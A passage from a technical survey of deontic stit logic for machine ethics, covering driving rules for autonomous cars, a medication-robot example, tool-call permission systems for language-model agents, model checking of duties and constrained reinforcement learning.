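2. Every such choice also ensures χ, since α stays in its lane until someone has given way.
3. By rule 6, some optimal choice does not deliberately ensure χ. That is possible only if χ is settled.

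Both rules can then hold only when the car can do nothing but wait. They conflict because g stands for both having the right of way and having a perfect gap. If a separate sentence q stands for "there is a perfect gap", conservative driving becomes q R ¬p. The car can then edge over, obtain the right of way and take an imperfect gap without breaking either rule.

### Accidents between other cars

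Under RSS, a car is responsible only for avoiding accidents between itself and others. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas object that a driver can also facilitate an accident between other people. If a car brakes again and again, the car behind it may have to brake as well, until a third car runs into the second. They argue as follows, with *crash* standing for an accident between two other cars:

1. A car that facilitates the accident deliberately sees to it, so [α dstit: *crash*] is true.
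2. According to RSS, the accident isn't α's concern, so α may refrain from refraining from facilitating it.
3. Refraining from refraining is the same as doing.
4. RSS therefore allows α to facilitate the accident.

Step 3 is a theorem, but steps 1 and 2 are open to question. To test step 1, suppose the third driver may be attentive or distracted.

| | Third driver attentive | Third driver distracted |
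|---|---|---|
| α brakes repeatedly | no crash | crash |
| α drives steadily | no crash | no crash |

Neither of α's choices ensures a crash, so [α dstit: *crash*] is false everywhere in the table, even where the crash happens. α also doesn't refrain from ensuring a crash when it drives steadily, since it was never able to ensure one. The formula therefore treats reckless braking and steady driving alike. It fits only a manoeuvre that leaves the other drivers no way to avoid a crash, and facilitating an accident usually doesn't do that.

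The formula *crash* ∧ ◇[α cstit: ¬*crash*] does better. It means that a crash happens which α could have prevented, and it is true only in the top right cell. This is close to Jiang and Naumov's definition of responsibility. But it would also be true of a bystander who could have prevented the crash by blocking the road beforehand. And if the third driver has even a tiny chance of crashing behind a steady car, none of α's choices ensures ¬*crash*, so the formula is false. In real traffic, facilitating an accident mostly means making it more likely, for example by raising the chance from one in a thousand to one in fifty, and dominance logic has no operator for that.

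Step 2 infers a permission from the absence of responsibility. If "permitted" means only "not forbidden", the step is correct, because nothing in that part of RSS forbids a car from facilitating accidents between others. But then step 4 means only that RSS has a gap, which traffic law or another rule could fill. If RSS actually granted the permission, the problem would be worse, because anyone adding such a rule would first have to withdraw the permission. RSS might also be using "responsible" to assign blame after a crash, which is a different question from what a car may do. Rule 5 complicates matters further because it requires a car to avoid "an accident" without specifying whose.

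Shea-Blymyer and Abbas are right that RSS needs a rule about accidents between other cars, but their formula would not supply one, because a car could obey it and still go on braking.

### Two earlier systems for robots

Konstantine Arkoudas, Selmer Bringsjord and Paul Bello applied Horty's ideas to hospital robots in 2005, using Murakami's axioms. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas describe the result as a proof system for a simplified version of Horty's logic. The system determines whether an obligation follows from a trusted set of others, which is useful for finding out what a rulebook implies before anyone builds a robot. The right-of-way rule does the most harm here, because if the naive rule is in the trusted set and the car can't stop, the system will correctly derive that the car ought to make everyone else yield.

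In *A Model for Regulating of Ethical Preferences in Machine Ethics* (2018), Baniasadi, Parent and colleagues tried to combine reasoning from rules with reasoning from consequences. They used Horty's ought for the consequences and an operator by Lorini and Giovanni Sartor for the rules, and called the combined logic E-STIT. They stored their specification in IDP, a knowledge base system developed in Leuven. IDP extends first-order logic with features such as types and definitions, and can use the same stored knowledge for several kinds of inference.

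Both borrowed operators can give unwanted results. Lorini and Sartor's operator, "agent i rationally sees to it that A", is true when i's present choice is irrational or ensures A. An agent that makes an irrational choice therefore "rationally sees to" everything, including contradictions. The version of Horty's ought that Baniasadi and colleagues set out also compares choices as wholes rather than state by state. With the ward's values, it would again permit the medication robot to leave the medicine on the table.

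### Fairness without an agency operator

Some formal work on machine ethics leaves out agency. Priya and Rao (2025), in *Deontic Temporal Logic for Formal Verification of AI Ethics*, extend standard deontic logic with temporal operators and with quantifiers such as "for every system". They use linear time because it is simpler and because they think an AI system's obligations typically unfold along a single run.

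Their language can express that system x performs action a, but not what x guarantees by doing so. This loses little for the systems they study, which are classifiers that map a person's features to a label such as "high risk". The classifier alone determines the label, so it can't allow a label without ensuring it. The omission matters when a judge reads the label and decides whether to release someone, because the logic can't separate what the classifier brought about from what the judge brought about.

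Priya and Rao count a system as fair as long as it does not consider sensitive attributes, such as gender, in its decisions. They count it as explainable if it provides information about how much each feature mattered, either by itself or through an external algorithm. An ethical system must be explainable to humans. Four of their axioms for fairness are, in simplified notation:

- *ethical* → G *fair*
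- *biased* → ¬*ethical*
- ¬*fair* → *biased*
- ¬*biased* U *fair*

None of the four contains an operator for obligation or permission. Priya and Rao acknowledge that axioms of this kind describe an ideal system that already complies. An unfair system therefore fails to count as ethical under these formulas but doesn't violate a duty, and the formulas imply nothing about what its operator ought to do next.

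The last two axioms are also too strong together. If a system is not fair now, it is biased now, so "not biased until fair" is already false. Any system that satisfies both axioms is therefore fair now, and if the axioms hold at every moment, no system is ever unfair.

Another of their formulas, G(¬*fair* U *fair*), is meant to rule out a system that keeps losing and regaining fairness. But ¬*fair* U *fair* is true whenever the system is fair now or later, so a system that is fair only every other day still satisfies the whole formula. They need FG *fair*, which is true only if the system eventually becomes fair and stays fair.

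Priya and Rao used an automated theorem prover to assess COMPAS, which predicts whether people will reoffend, and a system that predicts loan approvals. Both systems satisfied some of the fairness and non-discrimination properties and failed others. These results depend on how Priya and Rao define fairness, and they note that different definitions can conflict.

In *Formal Raising*, Drechsler and Plump (2026) propose building checkable ethical properties into an AI system's development from the start, and they cite Priya and Rao's work as a precedent for adding temporal requirements. Their program gives each property a priority instead of running Priya and Rao's logic. It compares two actions at the highest priority where their violation counts differ, and ranks the one with fewer violations higher. If an attacker asks where someone is, a lie violates truthfulness, at priority 50, while the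 truth endangers a life, at priority 100, so the program ranks the lie higher. If no priority separates the two actions, it reports a tie.

In this scheme each action has a fixed list of violations, so someone must decide in advance whether handing over medicine that a patient may refuse counts as one. The distinction between admitting and ensuring was meant to answer that question. Drechsler and Plump stress that the program's answer can be no better than the description of the situation it receives.

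*A Computational Ethical Framework for Financial Digital Phenotyping for Mental Health* (Adedeji, Farayola and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar approach, using logic from another source, to write rules for a system that would infer people's mental health from their financial data. One rule forbids the system to collect or use data without valid consent. Another makes consent invalid at all times after a participant withdraws it. Read literally, this second rule prevents anyone who withdraws consent from ever giving it again.

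Adedeji and colleagues checked the rules with Z3, a program that searches for a situation satisfying a set of formulas. Z3 found one, but in it the system collected no data, used none and had no supervisor. They then described a violation of each rule, and Z3 found every violation impossible. The result was guaranteed by definition, because they had turned each obligation into a constraint that must be true. Treating obligations this way brings back the old problem of reading "ought" as "necessarily", and it leaves no room for rules about what to do after a breach.

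Legislation is harder to formalize without agency. Lawniczak (2025), in *Logical Modalities within the European AI Act*, points out that the act gives different duties to providers, importers and authorities. Some duties arise for one party when another fails. For example, if a body that assesses AI systems no longer meets its requirements, the authority that approved it must restrict, suspend or withdraw the approval. To express such duties, Lawniczak encoded a temporal deontic stit logic in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL. The software proved most of the axioms but found no model of them, presumably because every model is infinite, since time that never ends or loops back requires infinitely many moments. Existing tools therefore can't yet confirm in this encoding that a set of legal rules is consistent.

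### Permissions for language-model agents

A language-model agent uses a language model to choose which tools to call, such as a search, a payment or an email. Developers commonly restrict these agents by limiting the calls they may make. Lo, Alaoui Ismaili and Dessureault (2026), in *Responsibility Boundaries for Agentic Systems*, describe one system, Progent, that compares the tool's name and the details of the call with a written policy. In their own design, a small program checks, before each call runs, that the tool is on the agent's list, the caller has authority, the agent has not used up its quota, and any required human approval covers this operation. They prove that no forbidden call can run, whatever the model outputs, provided that the checks are correct and every call passes through them. The proof does not cover what an authorised tool does once it runs.

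These permissions mostly apply to types of action, as von Wright's did in 1951, and not to outcomes. Suppose a language model controls the medication robot and has three tools: *hand over*, *call nurse* and *leave on table*. Blocking *leave on table* gives the same labels as the bedside model, with K1 and K2 permitted and K3 forbidden. But we can't tell from the list of permitted and blocked tools alone whether the robot has a permitted way to ensure that the patient takes the dose, because that also depends on which histories each call leaves open. We therefore can't use the list alone to distinguish WA(D) from WE(D).

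Each entry on a list of permitted calls allows every call that fits its description, so it is a strong permission for a type of action. For example, a robot permitted to send email is permitted to send a patient's record to a stranger. Developers can narrow the entry, for instance to addresses within the hospital, but they have to think of each exception.

Several permitted calls can also produce a forbidden result together. The robot may be permitted to read a record and to post a message on a public page, and by doing both it can disclose the record. The formula ¬WA(*disclosed*) would rule that out, but a list applied to one call at a time does not. CaMeL, another system that Lo and colleagues discuss, goes further by tracking which data a call depends on, and can block the call on that basis.

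A list of allowed calls contains no duties, so it can't require a robot to call a nurse. In *Architecting Agentic Communities using Design Patterns*, Milosevic and Rabhi (2026) add duties using a standard for describing organisations. Their language-model agents and human staff fill roles and hold tokens called burdens (obligations), permits (permissions) and embargos (prohibitions). An agent can pass a duty to another agent or a person, and the tokens record who has it. But a burden to "get the dose taken" is as ambiguous as the English phrase unless someone specifies whether the holder must ensure that the dose is taken or only try.

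Despite these losses, permissions on calls are practical because a program can check a tool's name and the details of a call without predicting what will happen afterwards. A permission about outcomes is only as reliable as the model used to predict them.

Nobody seems to have published a stit semantics for language-model agents. The nearest work concerns agents that learn from rewards, through reinforcement learning. *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) translates the usual model of such an agent, with its states, actions, probabilities and rewards, into a stit model. Because an agent can return to the same state many times, the translation gives each visit its own index in the stit model's tree. In *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2024) check whether obligations hold in simplified models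 of agents controlled by neural networks.

A similar construction for a language-model agent could place a moment wherever the model is about to call a tool, and treat each possible call as a choice. Rong and Ding's system would suit this, since it labels actions as allowed and divides time into steps. The modeller would have to decide whether to attribute the randomness in the model's output to the agent or to chance. If the agent chooses the call, then an agent that makes a forbidden call one time in a thousand violates its duty only on those occasions. If it chooses only the probabilities of the calls, each of its choices leaves the forbidden call possible, including on the 999 occasions when it doesn't make that call.

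## Checking a system against the formulas

An engineer who has written a ward's rules as formulas can ask three questions, and each needs its own method.

- Do the rules contradict each other or imply something unwanted? This concerns the formulas alone, and a proof can answer it.
- Does this particular robot have a given duty? Duties depend on the choices and values in a model, so the engineer needs model checking, an algorithm that decides whether a formula holds in a given finite model.
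- Does the robot fulfil the duty? To answer this, the engineer also needs the program that selects the robot's actions.

A robot can have a duty not to leave medicine on the table and still leave it there every evening, so confirming that the duty exists does not show whether the robot fulfills it.

### Proof search

Lyon and van Berkel use *labelled sequents*, in which u: p means that p is true at world u. A sequent has facts about worlds on its left, such as "w and u belong to the same choice of agent i" or "u is ideal for i", and labelled formulas on its right. The sequent means that if all the facts hold, at least one of the formulas is true. *Automating Agential Reasoning* (2019) covered stit logics without duties, and Lyon's *Refining Labelled Systems for Modal and Constructive Logics with Applications* (2021) introduced these calculi for stit logics with duties.

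To test a formula, the algorithm applies the rules backwards and in effect tries to describe a model in which the formula is false. If every attempt ends in a contradiction, the formula is valid and the steps form a proof. Take the ability reading of "ought implies can", ⊗p → ◇[i cstit: p]:

1. Suppose the formula is false at some world. Then p is true at every ideal world, but none of i's choices ensures p.
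2. At least one world is ideal. Call it z.
3. The choice that contains z doesn't ensure p, so it also contains a world u where p is false.
4. Ideal worlds form whole choices, so u is ideal.
5. By step 1, p is true at u, which contradicts step 3.

Steps 2 and 4 use conditions on ideal worlds, and each condition has its own rule in the calculus. A modeller who rejects a condition can remove its rule. Van Berkel and Lyon built calculi this way for their ten readings of "ought implies can", and used failed proof searches to show that some readings don't follow from others.

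A proof search fails when it reaches a description of some worlds that contains no contradiction and requires nothing further. The algorithm then turns this description into a finite countermodel, so the engineer gets either a proof or a countermodel to inspect rather than just a yes or no.

Without a further safeguard, the search might never end. Lyon and van Berkel give the example ◇[1 cstit: p] ∨ ◇[2 cstit: q], where each of two agents has at most two choices. The formula is false only if, at every world, agent 1's choice includes a world where p is false and agent 2's choice includes a world where q is false. The search keeps adding worlds to meet this condition, and the condition applies to the new worlds too. Yet a single world where p and q are both false is a countermodel, since it meets the condition by itself.

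The remedy is loop checking. The algorithm keeps a tree that records which world produced which. If a world has the same formulas and the same ideal status as one of its ancestors other than the root, the algorithm stops adding companions to it. In the countermodel, links to the repeated world go to the ancestor instead. Only finitely many formulas can occur in a search, so every branch of the tree eventually repeats and the search ends. According to Lyon and van Berkel, an earlier algorithm by Negri and Pavlović for stit without duties fails on this example.

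Such a search can find conflicts among rules that don't look wrong individually. Let N be "the robot calls a nurse", and suppose a ward's rulebook contains the duties ⊗D (the robot ought to ensure the dose) and ⊗¬N (it ought not to call a nurse), together with the fact □([robot cstit: D] → N) (if the robot ensures the dose, it necessarily calls a nurse). In any ideal choice, the robot ensures the dose and therefore calls a nurse, but the second duty requires that it not call one, so the rules are inconsistent with the fact.

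Lyon and van Berkel describe three uses of their algorithm. Duty checking determines what an agent ought to do given certain duties and facts. In their example, Yara has promised to return a hammer to Kai before noon, and she will be on time if she walks. It doesn't follow that she ought to walk, because in one countermodel driving is also quick enough and is an ideal choice. Compliance checking determines whether a choice an agent is considering fits her duties and the facts, and joint fulfilment checking determines whether she can meet all her duties together. In this logic, an ideal choice meets all of an agent's duties, so joint fulfilment fails only when the duties and facts are inconsistent, as in the rulebook above.

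These calculi describe a single moment, so a rule that contains "next" or "always" needs a temporal system such as Rong and Ding's.

### Decidability and complexity

A search that is certain to end may still take far too long. Balbiani and colleagues' results on checking consistency cover only cstit and "settled", not duties. Adding duties can't make the problem easier, because every formula without them still belongs to the larger language. Murakami showed that the problem stays decidable with Horty's ought.

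Operators for groups can make the logic undecidable. Suppose three agents' choices are the three coordinates of a grid, with one history in each cell. An operator for agent 1 fixes that agent's coordinate and lets the other two vary, so it covers a plane of cells. An operator for agents 2 and 3 together fixes both of their coordinates, so it covers a line. A logic with operators for the lines in all three directions is S5³, a three-dimensional version of S5. Balbiani and colleagues cite Roger Maddux's proof that S5³ is undecidable, and contrast it with stit for individual agents, which is decidable for any number of agents.

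Grossi and colleagues, following Horty, describe group operators that treat a group's choice as the overlap of its members' choices. With three agents and an operator for every group, a formula can therefore fix any two agents' choices and let the third agent's vary. As a result, no algorithm can decide, for every formula, whether it is consistent. This remains true when chance also affects the outcome, because a formula can require the three choices together to determine the truth of every basic sentence it contains.

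| Operators besides "settled" | Checking consistency |
|---|---|
| cstit, one agent | NP-complete |
| cstit, two or more agents | NEXPTIME-complete |
| cstit and Horty's ought, two or more agents | decidable, and at least as hard as without the ought |
| cstit for every group, three or more agents | undecidable |

The temporal systems with an operator for what all agents jointly bring about avoid this difficulty because they have no operators for pairs among three agents. An engineer who needs rules for arbitrary groups of robots can still check those rules in a given finite model.

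### From an automaton to a duty

Engineers usually describe a controller as an automaton, not as a tree of histories. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas therefore define a *stit automaton*, which has finitely many states, a set of actions, and transitions between states. Each state's label lists the basic sentences true there, and each transition has a weight. An action can have several possible next states, but two different actions in a state can't lead to the same next state. Unrolling all the automaton's runs from a given state produces a stit model.

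An accumulation function combines the weights along an infinite run into one value. This value can be the lowest weight, the long-run average, or a discounted sum, which multiplies the weight at step i by γⁱ for some γ between 0 and 1. For example, if each weight is the time to a collision, the lowest weight measures how close the car ever comes to colliding.

The check for whether every optimal action ensures A uses CTL*, a temporal logic for branching systems. CTL* adds ∀ ("on every path") and ∃ ("on some path") to operators such as X, G and F. For example, ∀G ¬*collision* means that no run ever reaches a collision, while ∃F *exit* means that some run eventually reaches the exit. These formulas don't mention agents, so ∀ covers every run, regardless of whose choices lead to it. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas introduce agency by changing the automaton so that it allows only one first action. That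 action ensures any formula that holds on all runs of the changed automaton.

To decide whether ⊙[α cstit: A] holds in a state, their algorithm proceeds as follows:

1. List the actions available in the state.
2. For each action, build a copy of the automaton that must start with that action and afterwards behaves like the original.
3. Find the best and worst values of any run of the copy. These form the action's interval.
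4. Discard an action if the worst value of another action is higher than its best value. The remaining actions count as optimal.
5. For each optimal action, check the CTL* formula ∀A in its copy. The duty holds if every check succeeds.

In step 2, each copy leads into an unchanged version of the automaton. If the algorithm instead only deleted the other actions from the starting state, the agent would also lack them whenever it returned there. If A means that the agent *deliberately* sees to something, the algorithm also checks that the result was not settled.

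The method for step 3 depends on the accumulation function. If the function takes the lowest weight, the algorithm only needs to examine runs that end up repeating a single cycle, since any other run has the same value as one of these. If the function takes a discounted sum, the algorithm uses value iteration, a standard method for finding the best course of action in a system with rewards, and repeats it with negated weights to find the worst value.

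The algorithm's complexity is O(2σ(|T| + c + |T| × 2^|φ|)), where σ is the largest number of transitions out of any state, |T| the number of states and transitions, c the complexity of finding the extreme values, and |φ| the length of the CTL* formula. For a fixed σ, the complexity of the CTL* checks grows linearly with the size of the system and exponentially with the length of the formula. Lengthening the formula from 10 to 20 symbols raises the factor 2^|φ| from about a thousand to about a million, so it is more efficient to check several short rules separately than as one long formula.

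Checking a conditional duty means comparing only the runs on which the condition holds. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas assume that the first τ steps of any run show whether it meets the condition. Their algorithm then builds an automaton for each τ-step beginning that meets it. There can be up to σ^τ such beginnings, or 6,561 when σ is 3 and τ is 8. The pseudocode seems to contain a slip, because it sets an action's worst value to the highest of the worst values found for these beginnings, whereas Horty's definition needs the lowest. If two beginnings had worst values of 0 and 5, the action would get 5 instead of 0, and the algorithm could wrongly discard another action whose best value was 4.

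### The highway controller

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas implemented the algorithm in Python, using the model checker nuXmv for the CTL* formulas. They applied it to a highway controller published by Alain Girault in 2004, which lets a car join a highway, cruise and leave. No collision can occur if every car uses the controller. Their automaton also allows for cars without it, so a collision is possible from every state except *doNotEnter*, where the car has safely given up on joining.

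The automaton passed three tests that don't involve duties. The car can eventually get onto the highway, it can reach the exit lane within four steps, and at least one future contains no collision. But outside *doNotEnter*, the car has no duty to ensure that it never collides, or even that it doesn't collide at the next step. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas explain that another car might hit the car whatever it does, so none of its actions ensures safety.

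A conditional version of the duty also fails. It says that, *given* that no collision ever occurs, the car ought to ensure that none occurs. The condition only restricts which runs the algorithm compares, so the duty is not a tautology, although it sounds like one. The best actions must still ensure safety on all their runs, and none does. No fixed number of steps can establish that a run stays free of collisions forever, so this duty falls outside the algorithm's stated scope, but the answer is correct by the definition.

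The explanation that every action might lead to a collision doesn't quite fit the automaton. Two actions in one state can't share a next state, so a single collision state can't be a possible result of every action. The diagram's caption describes *collide* as a separate action. On that reading, the car can avoid an immediate collision by choosing any other action, and it has no duty to do so only because colliding counts as optimal. To match the explanation, the automaton would need a different collision state for each action.

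Shea-Blymyer and Abbas then added a second car to the automaton. In this version, a collision occurs only if the first car refuses to yield while the second drives aggressively. They also tried this version with different weights. The table shows the results in *passEntry*, the state next to the collision.

| | Original | Second car added | Second car, different weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car ought to ensure no collision at the next step | false | true | false |
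| The car may drive assertively | true, trivially | false | true |
| The car may drive aggressively | false | false | true |

The last two columns describe the same states and actions. In the middle column, a high weight makes yielding the only optimal action. In the last column, refusing to yield is also optimal. The car then gains permission to be assertive only together with permission to be aggressive, and it loses its duty to avoid an immediate collision.

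Shea-Blymyer and Abbas also supposed that the car was an ambulance that sometimes needs to leave the highway early. The original automaton has permission to reach the exit lane within four steps. Since permission here is the dual of obligation, this means only that an optimal action *might* lead to the exit in time. In the modified automaton, the permission can fail once the car is on the highway, if the weights make it optimal to keep cruising courteously. They call this result ethically difficult because insisting on defensive driving prevents an early exit that might be necessary.

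They report no running times, so the study doesn't show how the method would perform on a controller with thousands of states.

### From having a duty to fulfilling it

These results concern what the car ought to do, not whether it does it. The modified automaton lets the car yield or refuse to yield, and the check does not determine which the car's software would choose.

To test a particular program, an engineer can compute the optimal actions in every state and then check that the program selects only those actions in all its runs. If d again marks an optimal choice, the test is ∀G d. If the engineer instead deletes the actions the program doesn't use before computing which are optimal, a program that always selects the same action in a given state will pass however badly it behaves, because the only action left in each state is optimal by default.

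Checking only that the required result occurs can miss a violation. If the medication robot had a duty to ensure the dose, it would violate that duty in h1, even though a log of h1 would show a successful outcome.

Computing the optimal actions once for each state works only if those actions don't depend on how the system reached the state. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas prove that duties don't depend on this history when runs are valued by discounted sums or long-run averages. Duties can depend on it when a run's value is its lowest weight. Suppose a car has already come within one second of a collision. Every continuation that stays at least one second away then gives the run a value of 1, so keeping one second away is as good as keeping ten, and the car can lose its duty to stay further away.

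### The medication robot as an automaton

Suppose the engineer turns the bedside model into a stit automaton and treats the patient's response as chance. The robot has three first actions, each with two possible results, and the weights give the six histories their usual values. The intervals are:

- K1, hand over the medicine: [0, 10]
- K2, call a nurse: [6, 6]
- K3, leave it on the table: [0, 8]

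No action's worst value is higher than another's best value, so all three actions count as optimal. The robot may therefore leave the medicine on the table, which Horty's test forbids. The results differ because the intervals mix the patient's two responses, so K1 with a refusing patient is compared to K3 with a cooperative one. This modelling decision changes what the robot is permitted to do, even though the rules and values are the same as before.

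The algorithm is also slightly more permissive than the definition of dominance when two intervals touch. If a dose taken from the table is worth 6 instead of 8, K3 has the interval [0, 6]. Calling a nurse (K2) is then never worse than K3 and sometimes better, so it dominates K3 even if the patient's response is a matter of chance. But the algorithm does not treat K3 as dominated, because it requires the worst value of K2 to be strictly higher than the best value of K3.

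| Value of a dose taken from the table | Comparison for each response | Dominance with the patient as chance | The algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | K3 forbidden | K3 permitted | K3 permitted |
| 6 | K3 forbidden | K3 forbidden | K3 permitted |
| 5 | K3 forbidden | K3 forbidden | K3 forbidden |

The engineer can restore Horty's comparison by recording the patient's choice in the automaton and building a copy for each combination of robot action and patient response. The algorithm would then compare 10 with 8 when the patient cooperates and 0 with 0 when the patient refuses. With five other agents who each have three actions, each robot action would need 243 copies. This method also doesn't apply to a patient who responds only after seeing what the robot does.

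The intervals also cover outcomes in which the agent later chooses badly. Suppose a controller receives 0 or 1 at every step, γ is 0.9, and its present action doesn't affect which rewards are available later. The later rewards total between 0 and 9 after discounting, so an action that earns 1 now has the interval [1, 10], and one that earns 0 has [0, 9]. Because these intervals overlap, the controller has no duty to take the better action. With these rewards, such a duty appears only if γ is below 0.5. A controller that gives future rewards heavy weight therefore has few duties under this test, unless a present choice rules out bad futures.

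### When a positive result misleads

A model checker derives duties from the weights, so its results don't show whether the weights are right. With the second set of weights, it correctly finds that the highway car may drive aggressively, but this isn't evidence that aggressive driving is acceptable. An engineer who adjusts the weights until a desired duty appears may remove another duty without noticing, so the engineer should recheck the whole set of rules after each change.

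Leaving a choice out of the model can make another choice permitted. If the modeller forgets K1, handing over the medicine, K3 becomes permitted even when the algorithm compares the choices separately for each response, because only K1 dominated it. A missing choice can also create a duty. If calling a nurse is the only action in the model, the robot "ought" to ensure the dose simply because it can do nothing else. Checking whether the robot could violate the duty would reveal this case, but not the missing K1.

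A label that covers more than one outcome can make a result sound stronger than it is. Suppose *delivered* covers both medicine that the patient has swallowed and medicine that the robot has merely handed over. With the comparison for each response, the robot ought to ensure *delivered*, because K1 and K2 both ensure it. A reader may conclude that the robot must get the patient to take the dose, but on h2 the patient refuses it. The highway automaton has a similar problem, since *collision* covers both hitting another car and being hit. A car can often avoid hitting another car but can't avoid being hit, and a single label can't express a duty about only one of them.

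## Finding policies that respect the constraints

When a check shows that a robot's program violates a duty, an engineer can repair the program by hand or have an algorithm search for a policy that complies. The engineer can rarely repair it by hand if the robot learned its behaviour by trial and error, because the policy is then a large table or a neural network tuned to collect reward, and no single line of it contains the mistake.

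### Rewards and probabilities

The usual model of such a robot is a Markov decision process (MDP). It has states, a set of actions for each state, a reward for each state, and a probability for each next state an action can lead to. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action. The value of a policy is the expected discounted sum of its rewards, with γ again as the discount factor.

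In an MDP for the medication robot, the patient takes the dose from the robot's hand with probability 0.7 and otherwise refuses. The robot has three policies: call a nurse at once, offer the dose and call a nurse after a refusal, or offer the dose and drop the matter after a refusal. The nurse always succeeds. Suppose the reward measures the time the robot saves on its round: 10 if the patient takes the dose from its hand, 4 if it needs a nurse, and 8 if it drops the matter. The discount factor γ is 0.9.

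| At the bedside | After a refusal | Probability that the patient takes the dose | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| hand over | drop the matter | 0.7 | 8.24 |
| hand over | call a nurse | 1 | 7.27 |
| call a nurse | (does not arise) | 1 | 3.6 |

The first value is 0.9 × 0.7 × 10 + 0.9² × 0.3 × 8. A robot trained on this reward alone will learn to abandon patients who refuse.

To rule that out, an engineer needs formulas about probability. Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) has the operator P≥λ, where P stands for probability instead of permission. Under a given policy, P≥0.9(F *taken*) is true in a state if at least 90 per cent of the runs from that state reach *taken*. The second and third policies meet this constraint at the bedside, but the first does not.

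P≥1 is slightly weaker than "on every path". If a robot tosses a coin at every step, "heads eventually" has probability 1, although there is a history on which the coin always shows tails. PCTL can also limit how likely a crash may be, as in P≤0.001(F *crash*), which was missing from the rule about facilitating accidents between other cars.

### Duties from expected reward

An MDP unrolls into a stit tree much as a stit automaton does, and the value of a history is its discounted total reward. Handing over the medicine leaves three histories open, with values 9, 6.48 and 3.24, while calling at once leaves one, with value 3.6. Neither choice dominates the other, so Horty's test permits both.

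Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, in *Generating Deontic Obligations From Utility-Maximizing Systems* (2022), replaced the dominance test with expected value and named the result Expected Act Utilitarianism. The name refers only to how the logic ranks actions and does not commit its users to utilitarian ethics. The quality of a choice K at moment m is

Q(K) = Σ Pr(m′ | m) × max Q(K′)

The sum is over the next moments m′ that K can lead to, and the maximum is over the choices K′ available at m′. The agent ought to ensure A if every highest-quality choice ensures A. Unlike the one-step comparison at the bedside, this calculation includes later choices, on the assumption that the agent will always make the best one.

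That assumption removes the interval test's problem with later bad choices. For the controller that earns 0 or 1 at every step, with γ at 0.9, taking the 1 leads to a total of 10 and taking the 0 to a total of 9, so the controller ought to take the 1. This conclusion holds for any other γ. However, the assumption implies a possibilist view of duty, and following that view can be a mistake for a robot that will not in fact choose best later.

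Under the time-saving reward, the medication robot ought to hand over the medicine, and after a refusal it ought to ensure that the patient misses the dose. This follows correctly from the reward, which leaves out the patient. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas consider such results useful because they show a designer which norms a reward function contains. Because a system may have thousands of duties, many of them trivial, such as a duty to start in the starting state, they used an optimisation routine to learn from a designer's feedback which duties are worth reporting, and tried it in a small pilot study.

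Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2024) derived strategic duties from an agent's optimal policies and added an algorithm that updates an existing policy until it meets a given duty. They tested three versions of the update on a simulated drone in wind and compared them with a shield, a separate component that blocks unsafe actions while the agent runs. A shield alone left the underlying policy unsafe, so the danger returned when they removed the shield.

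### One reward for the mission, one for the duty

In *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Makarova and Abbas leave the mission's reward unchanged and add the duty as a constraint. They look for the policy with the highest mission value among those that satisfy a PCTL formula in the starting state. For the medication robot and P≥0.9(F *taken*), the best of the three policies under this constraint is to hand over the medicine and call a nurse after a refusal, which lowers the mission value by about 0.97.

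Expected Act Utilitarianism derives duties from value, so the constraint should have its own reward function, which is why Makarova and Abbas call the problem bi-level. An agent that satisfies the duty acts optimally under this second, implied reward function, and it looks among the policies that do so for the one that is best for the mission. Makarova and Abbas don't construct the implied function, and their algorithm doesn't use it.

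Makarova and Abbas also doubt that the implied reward function can always take the usual form, which gives rewards step by step. Other researchers have shown that for some formulas of linear temporal logic, no such function guarantees that a reward-maximising policy satisfies the formula. Makarova and Abbas suspect that the same is true of PCTL. The implied function would then have to assign values to whole histories, and the natural criterion for choosing those values is the formula the engineer started with. They admit that this circularity seems to make the implied reward unnecessary, contrary to the basic premise that duties in stit logic derive from values.

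Probability thresholds create a further difficulty, even when values are assigned to whole histories. Suppose that after a refusal the robot calls a nurse with probability r and otherwise drops the matter. The patient then takes the dose with probability 0.7 + 0.3r, so the 0.9 constraint allows any r from two thirds to 1. But expected value is linear in r, so it is highest only at r = 0, only at r = 1, or the same for every r. No assignment of values therefore makes exactly the compliant policies optimal.

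The constraint is still usable. Van Berkel and Lyon's logic, which Makarova and Abbas mention, already marks what is permitted without deriving it from values, and a PCTL formula can do the same for policies. But the duty then comes from the engineer who wrote the formula, and the stit logic helps more to interpret the problem than to solve it.

A random policy can meet the threshold without protecting every patient. With r at two thirds, the robot meets the constraint exactly and its mission value is 7.60, higher than the 7.27 for always calling. By this standard, a robot that may randomise should therefore leave one refusing patient in three without a nurse. To protect each patient who refuses, the ward has to impose the constraint in the state after the refusal as well as at the bedside.

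### Improving a policy step by step

Makarova and Abbas adapt policy improvement, a standard method that changes a policy one state at a time. Their version considers only policies that assign a single action to each state, and works as follows:

1. Start with a policy that meets the constraint.
2. Compute the policy's value and, for each state, the probability of satisfying the required condition from there.
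3. In the state under review, score each available action by the average of these probabilities over the states it can lead to.
4. Discard the actions that score below the threshold λ. If no policy could satisfy the condition from this state, keep them all.
5. Switch to the remaining action with the highest value if this improves the policy.
6. Move to the next state, and stop when a full pass changes nothing.

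The method can stop at a local optimum, a policy that no single accepted change improves although a better compliant policy exists. The algorithm can escape by exploring. With probability ε, it picks one of the remaining actions at random and adopts it even if this lowers the value.

Makarova and Abbas tested the method on two small MDPs. They found the true best value by trying every policy, which is feasible only for models this small.

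| Model | Constraint | Best compliant value | Result without exploration |
|---|---|---|---|
| four states | reach s3 with probability at least 0.4 | 71.05 | 71.05 |
| four states | reach s2 without first reaching s3, with probability at least 0.56 | 69.98 | 69.98 |
| six states | reach s2 with probability at least 0.3 | 78.71 | 26.03 |
| six states | reach a goal without first entering a hazard, with probability at least 0.85 | 168.42 | a local optimum |

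In the first test, the starting policy had a value of 69.98 and reached s3 with probability 0.44. Changing the action in s1 raised the value to 70.39, and changing the action in s2 raised the value to 71.05 and the probability of reaching s3 to 1. This test was easy because the reward and the constraint favoured the same change.

In the third test, the starting policy had a value of 14.64 and differed from an optimal policy only in s4. But the algorithm visited s1 first, made a change there that raised the value to 26.03, and never reached an optimal policy. The order in which it visits the states can therefore make it miss two thirds of the attainable value.

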